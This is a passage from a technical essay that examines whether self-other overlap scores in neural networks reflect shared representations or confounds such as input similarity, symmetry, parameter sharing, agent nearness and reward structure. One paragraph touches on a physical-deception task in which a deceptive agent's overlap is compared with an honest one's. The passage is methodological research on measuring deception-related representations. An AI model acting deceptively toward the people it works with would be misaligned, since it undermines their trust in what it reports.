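Nobody appears to have published these measurements for a grid-world agent, but experiments on image-recognition networks show the same effect. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, scrambled an image network's weights with random noise in two different ways and compared the first layers of the two resulting networks on 20 pictures. The CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between two trained networks, one of which they had made by retraining the other on new images. Pictures that were similar at the input remained similar in all four networks, and the CKA scores largely reflected that similarity.

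Cui and colleagues corrected for this by using regression to estimate how much of each network's similarity table the input's similarity table could explain, then subtracting that part. The scrambled pair dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. The raw values were probably inflated because the test used only 20 pictures, but a larger test supports the correction. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected measure rated every pair of trained networks as more alike than randomised ones, while ordinary CKA did so for either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers randomised the weights. From the fifth block onwards, the corrected measure did so for at most 4%.

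However, this correction would not change the CKA score in the running example. The random layer's self and other tables are identical, so subtracting the same input table from both leaves identical remainders, and the corrected score is still 1. Cui and colleagues designed their method for two networks that receive the same inputs, not for two sets of inputs that the researcher has deliberately matched.

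*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined 79 network designs with random weights and found that they shared features with one another far above chance. These features were very different from the ones that trained networks share, so the input alone probably doesn't explain the similarities among trained networks. An untrained network may therefore match a trained agent's overlap score even though different features produce the overlap in each. Equal scores are a reason to doubt that training created the overlap, but they don't show what the trained network has learned.

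### The Frog and Toad experiment

Wyrick's study is the most detailed attempt to show that small networks learn features shared between self and other. In its game, two characters, Frog and Toad, move along a strip of 32 cells, which scrolls only if both keep going. Hopping over rough ground drains their energy, and a character that runs out is stuck. On each turn, a character can hop one space, jump to catch a fly and regain energy, leap five spaces using one unit of energy, or help by giving up one unit so that its partner gains two.

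The network's input is a list of 100 numbers. The first 32 describe the ground, with 1 for solid and 2 for rough. The next 32 represent the characters and what they are doing, and the 32 after that represent the flies. The last four give energy, scores and positions, which Wyrick standardised or set to zero in training.

Wyrick trained these networks by supervised learning, whereas the agents discussed so far learned by reinforcement. Wyrick generated about six million distinct game states by having the characters act at random, wrote a function that labelled each state with approximately the best action for Frog, and trained the networks to reproduce the labels. Wyrick considers it plausible that reinforcement learning would produce similar patterns, but did not test this. The study covered 50 configurations, typically with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units, and saved more than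 3,500 checkpoints (snapshots of a network during training).

To find mirror-like units, Wyrick compared each unit's average activation when neither character was in distress with its average when only Frog was, and when only Toad was. A unit's score is the smaller of the two increases:

score = min(Frog only − neither, Toad only − neither)

The Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index is the average score over all units. A unit that responds strongly to Frog's distress but not to Toad's adds nothing to it. The index was between 0.011 and 0.012 in the five checkpoints that Wyrick lists as strong examples, and between 0.0003 and 0.0005 in the five weak examples.

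The index peaked early in training, once the error on held-out states had fallen to about 0.06, and then declined steadily even as the network kept improving. One of the strong examples had been through the training data only once, and two others four times. Wyrick interprets this as the network relying most on shared representations when it has to be most flexible. Wyrick argues that suitable capacity, mutual dependence, and uncertainty about which character is which all encourage shared representations. Wyrick calls this uncertainty the "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it.

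The early rise in the index is evidence that random weights don't explain the whole effect. If they did, the index would have been at its peak before training. So the networks seem to have learned something that applies to both characters, but it is hard to say what.

The decline is less favourable to Wyrick's interpretation. A network could first learn to change its action whenever a certain symbol appears anywhere in the input, and only later learn to take account of whose symbol it is. That would also produce an early peak and a slow decline.

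### A detector for the number 9

The game writes distress as 9 for both Frog and Toad, although it uses different symbols when they are hopping (4 for Frog and 5 for Toad). A unit that detects 9s would respond when either character is in distress and would get a high score, even if the network had no representation of distress as a state that a character can be in. The two situations probably also share rough ground as a visual feature, since the characters lose energy there and their distress is likely to appear together with it.

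Suppose a very simple detector of this kind adds up the numbers in the characters' cells, subtracts a threshold of 11, and outputs zero if the result is negative. With both characters hopping, the sum is 4 + 5 = 9, so the output is 0. With only Frog in distress, the output is 9 + 5 − 11 = 3. With only Toad in distress, it is 4 + 9 − 11 = 2. With both in distress, it is 9 + 9 − 11 = 7, which is more than the 3 and the 2 put together. This is because the sum starts 2 below the threshold when both characters are hopping, and that shortfall reduces each of the two single-distress outputs by 2 but reduces the joint output by 2 only once.

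Wyrick reports average activations for the 17 first-layer units of one network and identifies four of them as mirror-neuron candidates. The last column below shows what each would do if the two separate increases simply added up:

| Unit | Neither | Frog only | Toad only | Both | Both, if increases add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.129 | 0.091 |
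| 12 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.109 | 0.078 |
| 13 | 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.102 | 0.075 |
| Invented detector | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

All four units exceed the sum, as the invented detector does. They also all respond more to Frog's distress than to Toad's, as the coding would predict, because Frog's number rises by 5 (from 4 to 9) and Toad's by 4.

In the dissertation, Wyrick interprets the strong response when both characters are in distress as evidence of a shared representation operating under uncertainty, because the network cannot tell the characters apart when both appear as 9s. Wyrick emphasises that units 3 and 7 rise 21-fold and 47-fold in this condition, but those multiples are large mainly because the units are almost inactive when nobody is in distress. Compared with their response to Frog's distress alone, the increases are about 2.1-fold and 2.4-fold, which is roughly what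 we would expect from a unit that counts 9s.

None of this proves that the four units are detectors for the number 9. Any unit with a threshold can exceed the sum, including one that represents distress in a richer sense. The units may also respond more strongly to Frog because the labels describe the best action for Frog, and Frog's own condition may matter more to that choice. The numbers fit the simple explanation at least as well as Wyrick's, so they don't support Wyrick's over it.

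Small differences between these figures also deserve little weight, because the dissertation gives two averages for the same units when only Frog is in distress: 0.048 and 0.042 for unit 3, and 0.054 and 0.044 for unit 7. With the lower averages, the expected sums when both are in distress fall to 0.078 and 0.080, so the measured values exceed them by even more.

The index evidently includes the network's four outputs, one for each action, as well as its hidden units. For the highest-scoring checkpoint, dividing the total score by the average gives 26 units, but that network had only 22 hidden units. A stronger output for leaping whenever a 9 appeared would therefore raise the index by itself. In the network in the table, an index of 0.0054 over 38 units implies a total of about 0.204. The scores of the 17 first-layer units add up to only 0.036, or 0.108 if negative scores count as zero.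 Unless Wyrick computed the index on different game states, a large part of it must come from the second layer and the outputs.

### The reply from the network's wiring

Wyrick's best reply is that the four units are connected to the network's actions in an organised way. Each has an unusually strong connection to one second-layer unit, with a weight of about 0.035, while most of the other first-layer units have negative weights to that unit, averaging −0.047. That second-layer unit strongly favours leaping, with a weight of 9.6, and counts against the other three actions. If the four units were just an accidental by-product of the coding, we might not expect training to have connected them so selectively to one action.

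The network also contains units that distinguish between the characters. Units 9 and 11 respond strongly when only Toad is in distress and hardly at all when only Frog is. They feed a second-layer unit that favours helping. Another second-layer unit, which also favours helping, combines their signals with those of three of the mirror-neuron candidates. Wyrick describes this mixed pathway as a basis for "affective empathy", because Toad's distress reaches it partly through the same units that respond to Frog's.

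This is good evidence that the network has learned to use the four units, although tracing weights gives weaker evidence than changing a unit's activation and observing the effect. But if a 9 in either position makes leaping a better choice, training will also connect a detector for the number 9 to leaping. The weights therefore show what the signal is used for, but not whether it represents distress or a numeral.

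The candidates also contribute fairly little to helping. Multiplying each weight into the mixed unit by the activation Wyrick reports when only Toad is in distress gives the three candidates about a quarter of the unit's listed positive input. Units 9 and 11, which respond specifically to Toad, supply the rest. The candidates matter most in the pathway to leaping, which Wyrick calls self-preservation, and leaping is the action this network most often gets wrong.

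Wyrick could also point out that every network in the study received the same 9s, yet some had an index close to zero. So the coding alone can't be enough to produce the overlap. But the shared symbol can make a shared unit easy to learn without making it inevitable, because a network can also use separate units to detect a 9 in different cells. The weak examples may also have learned less about distress of any kind. Their errors were larger than those of the strong examples (0.077 to 0.081, against 0.054 to 0.059), and four of the five had three hidden layers, while none of the strong examples had more than two.

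A direct test would be to retrain the networks with a different symbol for each character's distress, but nobody appears to have done this. If the mirror-like units appeared again, a detector for a single numeral could not explain them. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because separate symbols would also remove the uncertainty about which character is which, which Wyrick's theory treats as one cause of such units.

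## Could symmetric observations or position coding produce the overlap?

Symmetry and position coding can each produce high overlap in an agent with no shared self-other code. When nothing in the input marks which agent the network controls, overlap can be perfect before any learning. When two agents stand close together, a network that encodes its own position and the other's entirely separately can still score well above zero. Symmetry can also make one of two equally capable networks score lower than the other, so a low score doesn't rule out a shared code.

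### Exchanging two agents

An observation symmetry is a transformation that leaves the task or the distribution of inputs unchanged. In the running example, swapping the agents is a symmetry of the task if both agents move by the same rules and earn the same reward for eating. If they trade places and each does what the other would have done, the same events follow with the names swapped. The physical-deception task has no such symmetry, because only the blue agent's input identifies the goal.

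Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways in which a function can respect this symmetry. It is invariant if reordering the agents leaves its output unchanged, and equivariant if reordering the agents reorders its outputs in the same way:

invariant: f(σ·x) = f(x)

equivariant: f(σ·x) = σ·f(x)

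Here x lists the agents' inputs and σ reorders a list. The number of agents beside the food is invariant. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the best return a team can achieve is also invariant when the rewards and rules are symmetric. The agents' moves are equivariant, so if agent A is eating while agent B walks towards the food, swapping their inputs should make B eat and A walk.

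A symmetric task doesn't require an agent to respond alike to both halves of a swapped pair, and often requires different moves. The pressure towards overlap comes from how designers use the symmetry when they build and train agents.

### One network for several agents

Parameter sharing means controlling several agents with one network. Suppose one network controls both agents in the running example, with agent A beside the food and agent B far away. A's input is the self observation. B's input at the same moment has B's distant mark in the self plane and A's mark, beside the food, in the other plane. This is exactly the other observation of the swapped pair. The shared network therefore trains on both halves of every swapped pair equally often, and swapping leaves its distribution of inputs unchanged. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has the same effect as long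 as the copies are up to date.

Because one network controls both agents, a detector for "someone is beside the food" is useful in both roles, though the network won't necessarily have one. If a researcher records A's and B's activations at the same moment and finds them alike, that is not evidence that either agent has a model of the other, since the same network produced both, each time from the point of view of the agent it was controlling.

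The effect is strongest when the input doesn't mark which agent is receiving it, as when both agents appear in a single plane. A shared network then produces identical activations for both. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents sharing a network without such a mark cannot learn different policies. The usual remedy is to add each agent's label to its observations, and Terry and colleagues prove that this lets the agents reach optimal policies.

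*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) tests networks with shared parameters in a game where two agents each choose one of two actions, and both earn a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Without labels, if the shared policy always picks the same action for the same input, the agents always match and earn nothing. If it picks the first action with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. The ordinary networks in the study leveled off near 0.5.

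Patil and colleagues then gave each agent a new random number at every step and had each agent ignore those with lower numbers. Success rose to 100%. Overlap between the two agents would have been perfect in the networks that failed, and the random numbers would have lowered it in the network that succeeded. But these numbers carry no lasting information about an agent, so an arbitrary tag can lower overlap as easily as a self-representation can.

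Labels can move overlap in either direction, depending on how the researcher builds the pair. With walls, each observation in the running example contains 27 ones, and a swapped pair shares 25 of them, so the input similarity is 25/27, or 0.926. Adding an agent label to each observation brings its total to 28. If the researcher shows agent A both halves of the pair, A's label appears in both, and the similarity rises to 26/28, or 0.929. If the researcher uses B's own input as the second half, the labels differ, and the similarity falls to 25/28, or 0.893.

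A label can also affect what agents learn. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents with a shared network and individual labels to reach a single goal in grid worlds from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells. With labels, the agents coordinated stably in small, uncrowded worlds but not in crowded ones. Without labels, stable coordination disappeared and the success rate no longer depended on crowding. Yamaguchi did not measure overlap, but the result suggests that removing labels from a trained system's design may change other things about the agents too.

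### Networks that ignore the order of agents

Some architectures build the symmetry into the network itself. In the design by Xu and colleagues, a central network receives every agent's observation, and each layer computes an output for agent i in two parts:

v(xᵢ) + tanh(w(x̄))

The local part v depends only on agent i's own features xᵢ. The pooled part depends on x̄, the average over all agents, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. When two agents trade places, they also trade observations, so the average stays the same. The pooled part therefore adds the same vector g to both halves of the swapped pair.

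If the two local parts both have length ℓ and stand at right angles to g and to each other, the overlap is

‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + ℓ²)

The overlap score is 0.5 when the pooled part is as long as the local part and 0.8 when it is twice as long, whether or not the network has been trained. Xu and colleagues added the tanh to keep the emphasis on local observations, and it also limits this source of overlap. Without it, the score could be much higher for reasons unrelated to what the agents learned.

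Not every network that ignores order increases the overlap of a swapped pair. In *SPECTra* (2025), the network ignores the order of the other agents, but each agent encodes its own observation in a fixed place. With two agents, there is only one other and no order to ignore, so the design adds nothing to the overlap. The label "permutation-invariant" is therefore not enough to predict the effect, which also depends on whether the agent itself is among the inputs whose order the network ignores.

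### Equal ability, different similarity

So far, symmetry has raised overlap. It can also make similarity differ between networks that perform the same task equally well, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*.

Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, and stops responding to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can start at any angle φ:

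hᵢ(x) = max(0, cos(x − θᵢ)), where θᵢ = 90° × (i − 1) + φ

When φ is 0, an input at 0 degrees activates only neuron 1 and an input at 90 degrees activates only neuron 2, so their similarity is 0. When φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at about 0.71. They share one of those neurons, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. For any φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity is sin φ cos φ. The activation vectors always have length 1, so these dot products are also cosine similarities.

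At every φ, a linear readout can recover the exact direction if its weights turn with the neurons. The offset doesn't change what the network can do, but it moves this similarity anywhere between 0 and 0.5. It also affects CKA, which would be 1 if the two networks' tables of similarities matched. For four inputs spaced evenly around the circle, CKA between a network with φ = 0 and one with φ = 45° is only 0.82.

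Suppose the two inputs were the self and other halves of a pair. The overlap would be 0 in one network and 0.5 in the other, although both networks carry the same information and support the same behaviour. One of these values is therefore misleading, either the 0.5 because neither network has a shared code, or the 0 because a shared code is equally available in both.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also prove when the problem cannot arise. Let g be a symmetry, such as a turn of the circle. Similarities between all pairs of inputs stay the same if and only if there is an orthogonal matrix O, meaning a rotation or reflection of the activation space, such that

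h(g⁻¹·x) = O h(x)

for every input x. The matrix may depend on g but not on x. Some architectures guarantee this by design. The ring of four neurons fails the condition because turning the input switches different neurons on and off, which no single rotation of the activations can reproduce.

### Does this happen in trained networks?

A ring with four neurons is an extreme case. When the number of neurons n is a multiple of four and each still responds to half the circle, the gap between the highest and lowest similarity is

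Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n)

The formula gives 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.0015 for 64, the size of the hidden layer in the coin game. On this formula alone, the effect would be negligible in most small agents. It stops being negligible if each neuron responds to a narrower range of directions, or if training leaves only a few neurons with distinct functions.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the latter in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a hidden layer's activation. In one with 15 hidden neurons, noisy training lined the neurons up along four directions. The offset kept drifting as training continued, and the similarities drifted with it. A penalty on total activity had a similar effect, silencing all but four of the 15 neurons.

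They also trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two copies 25 degrees apart correlated with the offset (0.76), while the reconstruction error barely did (0.03). CKA between networks fell steeply as the difference between their offsets grew. Cui and colleagues' correction for similar inputs does not, in general, remove this effect.

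None of these networks controlled an agent, and their symmetry was continuous, whereas a square grid world has only eight rotations and reflections, but the argument still applies. We can rotate a trained agent's whole network by 90 degrees, so that it responds to each scene as the original did to that scene rotated back 90 degrees, with its moves rotated to match. If the task has no preferred direction, the new agent performs exactly as well. Its overlap for a swapped pair equals the original's overlap for that pair rotated back, which may differ from the original's overlap for the unrotated pair.

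Averaging over all eight versions of each scene removes this difference, because both agents then contribute the same eight values. The same holds for the ring, where the similarity averaged over every pair of directions 90 degrees apart is 1/π, or 0.32, regardless of the offset. A score from a few hand-picked scenes can still include the difference.

### Where the agents stand

Symmetry is about what stays the same when agents trade places. How much changes depends on the position coding, meaning whether the network receives a map of the whole world or a view centred on its own agent.

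Many environments combine absolute positions with agent-centred views. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) uses one such environment, the path-drawing game Connector, as a test. The smallest world has three agents on a 5-by-5 grid. Each agent receives its own position on the grid and a view of nearby agents centred on itself.

In a purely agent-centred view, the agent's own mark never moves. The other agent's position is a displacement r, and swapping the two agents turns r into −r. If we ignore walls and food, and assume that the codes for the two agents are orthogonal and equal in length, the overlap is (1 + s′)/2, where s′ is the similarity between the codes for r and −r. Even when s′ = 0, the overlap is 0.5, all of it from the fixed mark at the centre.

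When the observation is a whole map, swapping the agents changes both of their positions. A network could represent "I am in this cell" and "the other is in this cell" with separate units, the same units, or a mixture. High overlap is not enough to show that the network uses the same units, because the distance between the agents can also produce it.

### The effect of nearness

Let p and q be the codes for the two agents' cells, each a vector of length 1, and let s = p · q be their similarity. Networks often give neighbouring cells similar codes, so s is usually high when the agents are close. Let λ be the share of the position code that the network reuses for self and other, measured as the similarity between its codes for "self in this cell" and "other in this cell".

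The activation then has three blocks of units. The shared block responds to both agents, and the self-only and other-only blocks respond to one each. The remainder outside the shared block is orthogonal, meaning that the self-only and other-only codes have no units in common. Before and after the swap, the blocks contain:

| Block | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | √λ (p + q) | √λ (p + q) |
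| Self only | √(1 − λ) p | √(1 − λ) q |
| Other only | √(1 − λ) q | √(1 − λ) p |

The square roots make each agent's code have length 1 overall. The shared block is identical before and after, and contributes λ(2 + 2s) to the dot product. The other two blocks contribute (1 − λ)s each. The total is

λ(2 + 2s) + 2(1 − λ)s = 2(λ + s)

The squared length of either activation is

λ(2 + 2s) + 2(1 − λ) = 2(1 + λs)

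Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

overlap = (λ + s) / (1 + λs)

With s = 0.6 and λ = 0, the overlap is 0.6 even though the network reuses nothing between self and other. The score comes entirely from the similarity of the two cells' codes. The formula is symmetric in λ and s, so a network with λ = 0.6 and unrelated cell codes also has an overlap of 0.6, and a single overlap value cannot distinguish a shared code from two agents standing near each other.

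A series of values at different distances can. For illustration, suppose that s falls with the distance d between the agents as exp(−d²/4), with d measured in cells:

| Distance | s | Overlap if λ = 0 | Overlap if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

At a distance of one cell, both networks have high overlap. As the agents move apart, overlap falls towards 0 in the network with separate codes and levels off at λ in the other network. Researchers should therefore plot overlap against distance instead of reporting one average. An average depends heavily on which distances are common in the sample, and many interesting events, such as two agents competing for the same food, happen only at close range. In a 3-by-3 grid, the size that a reply to Carauleanu's 2023 talk described, agents can be at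 most 2.8 cells apart, so the curve may never level off.

The shape of the curve depends on the input format. With one plane per agent and a 1 in a single cell, any two different cells have s = 0 at the input, and a random fully connected layer does not encode which cells are neighbours, so the curve is flat until training changes it. With coordinates, the input similarity varies with the agents' positions. If the running example gave positions as row and column numbers, the agents' positions in the self observation would be (2, 3) and (5, 5), and the input similarity of the swapped pair would be 50/63, or 0.79. With the other agent in the adjacent cell (2, 4), it would be 32/33, or 0.97.

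Everything that stays fixed in a swap also lifts the curve. If the fixed part has squared length k and stands at right angles to the position codes, the overlap becomes

(2λ + 2s + k) / (2 + 2λs + k)

Setting λ = 0 and s = 0 gives the running example's values of 1/3 without walls (k = 1) and 25/27 with them (k = 25). A curve that levels off above zero is therefore evidence of reused position units only after the researcher has accounted for the fixed part. Even then, the reused units may indicate only that a cell is occupied.

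### A network that tracks two agents

In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues trained recurrent networks that come close to complete reuse. Recurrent networks carry their activation forward from one step to the next. Each network received the direction and speed of two agents moving in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to track both agents' positions.

Its 512 output units imitated place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The training target for each unit was the sum of its responses to the two agents:

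pᵢ = D(z₁, cᵢ) + D(z₂, cᵢ)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the agents' positions, cᵢ is the unit's preferred location, and D is largest when an agent is at that location. Swapping the agents leaves this sum unchanged, so λ is 1 in the target itself.

After training, Redman and colleagues mapped each hidden unit's average activity against one agent's position and then against the other's. The two maps were nearly identical. They found this unsurprising because the training loss didn't distinguish between the agents. Their scoring method didn't either, since it grouped the most active output units into two clusters, took the clusters' centres as the two positions, and matched the centres to the agents in whichever order gave the smaller error.

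The set-up may have made the agents even harder to tell apart than this suggests. The network's starting activation came from the same summed responses, which show that two places are occupied but not by whom. When the movements arrived, the network had no direct information about which belonged to which starting place. It could only have worked this out from indirect clues, such as a movement that would have taken one agent through a wall. This may partly explain why the networks made larger errors with two agents than single-agent networks made with one.

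Some hidden units responded to the agents' relative position, and many of these were most active when the agents were close together. Removing the units with the most information about relative position increased the tracking error more than removing the same number at random. A unit that responds to closeness adds to overlap at short range even without a common code for self and other, because swapping the agents reverses the direction between them but leaves the distance unchanged.

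These networks show that nearly identical position maps for two agents can arise without a self. They chose no actions for either agent and had no reason to treat one as "me". However, the summed target made sharing the natural solution, so the result doesn't show that networks share position codes whenever they track two agents.

A network with a different training target did develop separate codes for the two agents' locations. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict an agent's own future state and its partner's as separate outputs. Some units responded only to the agent's own location, some only to the partner's, and some to both. Another group responded to the distance between the two agents. Disabling 20 of these distance units worsened the network's distance predictions much more than disabling 20 random units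 did.

Fang and colleagues describe the division into types as spontaneous. Training produced it, but the designers had supplied the agent's and partner's states as separate inputs and required separate predictions. The two studies also differ in their tasks and architectures, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the target. The comparison does suggest that whether self and other share a position code depends heavily on what the network is trained to output.

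### Rats that watch other rats

Shared position codes also occur in animals. In *Spatial representations of self and other in the hippocampus*, Danjo, Toyoizumi and Fujisawa recorded place cells in rats that had to watch another rat in a T-shaped maze. The observer found its reward by going to the side opposite the other rat in one version of the task, and by going to the same side in another. The study used three pairs of rats.

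Under the opposite-side rule, 45 of 908 cells had a common place field, meaning they fired when either rat was in a particular part of the maze. In a separate analysis that accounted for direction of travel, 51 of 1,244 cells had such a field, more than expected by chance. The abstract calls these fields "identical" for self and other, but the test required only strong firing in the same place, not fields of the same shape. The researchers multiplied a cell's normalised firing rates for the two rats at each location and looked for high products.

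One confound is the observer's own plan. The observer used the other rat's position to decide where to go, so a cell that seemed to track the other rat might have been tracking the observer's goal. Danjo and colleagues compared the two rules to separate these possibilities. Of 434 cells, 252 followed the observer's goal and only 58 followed the other rat's position, so the observer's goal better explained most of the apparent responses to the other rat.

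The common fields in the side arms are harder to dismiss in this way. Under the opposite-side rule, the observer is heading left when it is in the left arm itself, but has to go right when the other rat is in the left arm. A cell that fires in both cases can't simply be coding the goal. Danjo and colleagues hypothesize that common fields might be a "mirror representation of place". A cell that fires whenever a location is occupied would also fit the recordings, and they leave open whether moving objects would have a similar effect.

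Later evidence is mixed. Forli and Yartsev (2023), in *Hippocampal representation during collective spatial behaviour in bats*, found hippocampal neurons that responded to another bat at a landing site but typically not to an object there. This is evidence, at least in bats, against a simple detector that responds to anything in a given place. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexed representation of others in the hippocampal CA1 subfield of female mice*, found that most cells represented another mouse's position relative to the observer. Such a code is closer to the relative-position units in Redman's networks than to a map on which self and other are interchangeable.

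The rat study is good evidence that single neurons can respond to the same place for self and other in a brain that also tells the two apart. It did not test whether the rats' choices depended on those neurons. A shared place field also concerns only location, so it is not direct evidence about whether the rat represents itself as a self.

An overlap score could easily miss such cells, because they make up only 45 of the 908, or 5%. If, for example, a network reused 5% of its position code for self and other, λ would be 0.05. With the agents close enough for s to be 0.6, the overlap would be 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a network that reused none of it.

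## Could rewards and chosen actions produce the overlap?

Rewards and chosen actions can both produce the overlap. Training makes a network's activations more similar for observations that have the same expected return or lead to the same action, regardless of which agent the event affects. The best evidence comes from a single-agent maze, where the learning algorithm determined whether returns or actions had more influence on this similarity. There is a serious argument that the effect of returns is not a confound, because caring about another agent's outcome may consist of valuing it like one's own.

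### How training draws observations together

In a typical policy network, each move a has its own list of weights wₐ, and its score is the dot product of those weights with the last hidden activation, h. The network turns the scores into probabilities pₐ. If moving left works out well, training pushes h in the direction

w_left − Σₐ pₐwₐ

When the agent should move left, training pushes h towards the weights for "left" and away from the average weights of all the moves. If the network assigns the same move probabilities to two such observations, the push has the same direction in both. Training an estimate of return, w · h, has a similar effect, because it pushes h along w until the estimate matches the return that the agent gets.

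Neither push depends on which agent the event concerns. Suppose two activations have length 1 and are at right angles, and training adds to each the same vector of length k, at right angles to both. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to k²/(1 + k²), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 3. Real training changes the weights rather than the activations directly, so the similarity won't follow this formula exactly, but it is still pushed upward.

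Equal returns allow high overlap but don't guarantee it. In a layer of 64 units, two observations get the same return estimate if one weighted sum of the activations is equal for both, and the activations can still differ in 63 other directions.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a network could discard without losing performance. In their example, an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor, which chooses the moves, needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic, which estimates the return, needs a separate state for each possible return, which depends on how many parts are left. The critic's states are not enough to choose a move, because a good part and a defective one can have the same expected return. In an actor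 compressed this far, every swapped pair with the same best move would have an overlap of exactly 1.

Trained actors can keep information about returns that an ideal actor doesn't need. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 16 video games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes a move more likely when it turns out better than expected but limits how much each update can change the probabilities. When they gave the actor and critic separate networks, the critic's activations carried 41% more information about returns than those of a single shared network, and the actor's carried 37% more. They attribute the actor's increase to the critic's influence on which situations the agent visits. So we should expect training to favour similar activations for observations with the same best move, but not to erase every other difference.

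### The food example under three kinds of reward

An agent's reward can also depend on what happens to another agent. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) uses the formula

R = αR_A + βR_B

where R_A is the agent's own payoff and R_B is the other's. Independent rewards have α = 1 and β = 0, and shared rewards have α = β = 1. Setting β to −1 gives opposed rewards, under which one agent's gain is the other's loss.

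In the running example, suppose that the food pays 1 to whoever eats it and that the episode then ends. Let X be the payoff the agent can expect from eating the food itself, and Y the payoff the other agent can expect. The observation's value, meaning its expected return, is αX + βY. If both agents behave in the same way, swapping them exchanges X and Y, so the two halves of the pair differ in value by

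(αX + βY) − (αY + βX) = (α − β)(X − Y)

This is zero for every swapped pair when rewards are shared, wherever the agents stand. When rewards are independent or opposed, it is zero only if both agents are equally likely to get the food and would get it equally soon.

The best moves follow a different pattern. To give the more distant agent a reason to approach, suppose that each attempted move fails one time in ten. The agents can pass through each other, a coin toss settles ties, and the discount factor is 0.99. The food is in row 2, column 2, and row 1 is at the top. The table gives the best move and the approximate value for each half of three swapped pairs:

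| Agents' cells (row, column) | Best moves | Shared | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) and (2, 5) | left, left | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| (2, 3) and (5, 2) | left, up | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| (2, 3) and (2, 1) | left, right | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Changing the rewards changes the values but not the best moves, which depend only on where the agents stand. In the original pair, with the distant agent in row 5, column 5, left and up are equally good from the corner. Whether that pair shares a move therefore depends on which of those two moves the agent happened to learn.

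Chosen actions could also explain the physical-deception result that Carauleanu and colleagues reported. Their policy network outputs only a velocity. The honest agent needs much the same velocity for both of its observations, while the deceptive agent often needs different ones. This difference could by itself make overlap higher in the honest agent.

### One maze, two learning algorithms

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, tested whether returns or actions shape a network's activations. They built a grid-world copy of a labyrinth previously used to study mice. The agent sees the maze from above and has to make six two-way choices to reach the goal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else.

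They trained one network with PPO and another with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns to predict the return from each possible move and usually picks the move with the highest prediction. Both networks had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units, and they differed only in their outputs. Both learned to solve the maze.

Halvagal and colleagues then compared two ways of pairing up the agent's positions in the maze. One was simply whether two positions have the same best move. The other was whether they are equivalent under a symmetry of the whole task. Such a symmetry, g, relabels positions and moves together without changing what leads where or what pays:

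P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′)

r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

Here P is the probability that move a leads from position s to position s′, and r is the reward. In a 2-by-2 grid with the goal in one corner, for example, the two cells next to the goal are symmetric. Each is one step away, but the agent has to move up from one and right from the other.

For every position, they recorded the activations in each layer, subtracted the average over all positions, and computed cosine similarities. In the DQN network, symmetric positions had similar activations, while positions with the same best move were not much more alike than average. In the PPO network it was the other way round. PPO also trains a critic, which here shared the network's body, but learning to choose moves evidently shaped the activations more than learning to estimate returns did.

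Halvagal and colleagues checked whether the two groupings were nearly the same, which would have made this contrast hard to interpret. Only 2.4% of all pairs of positions were symmetric, while 30% shared a best move. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best move, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best move were symmetric. Some similarity between same-move positions is therefore inevitable in the DQN network, but symmetry can't explain the PPO result.

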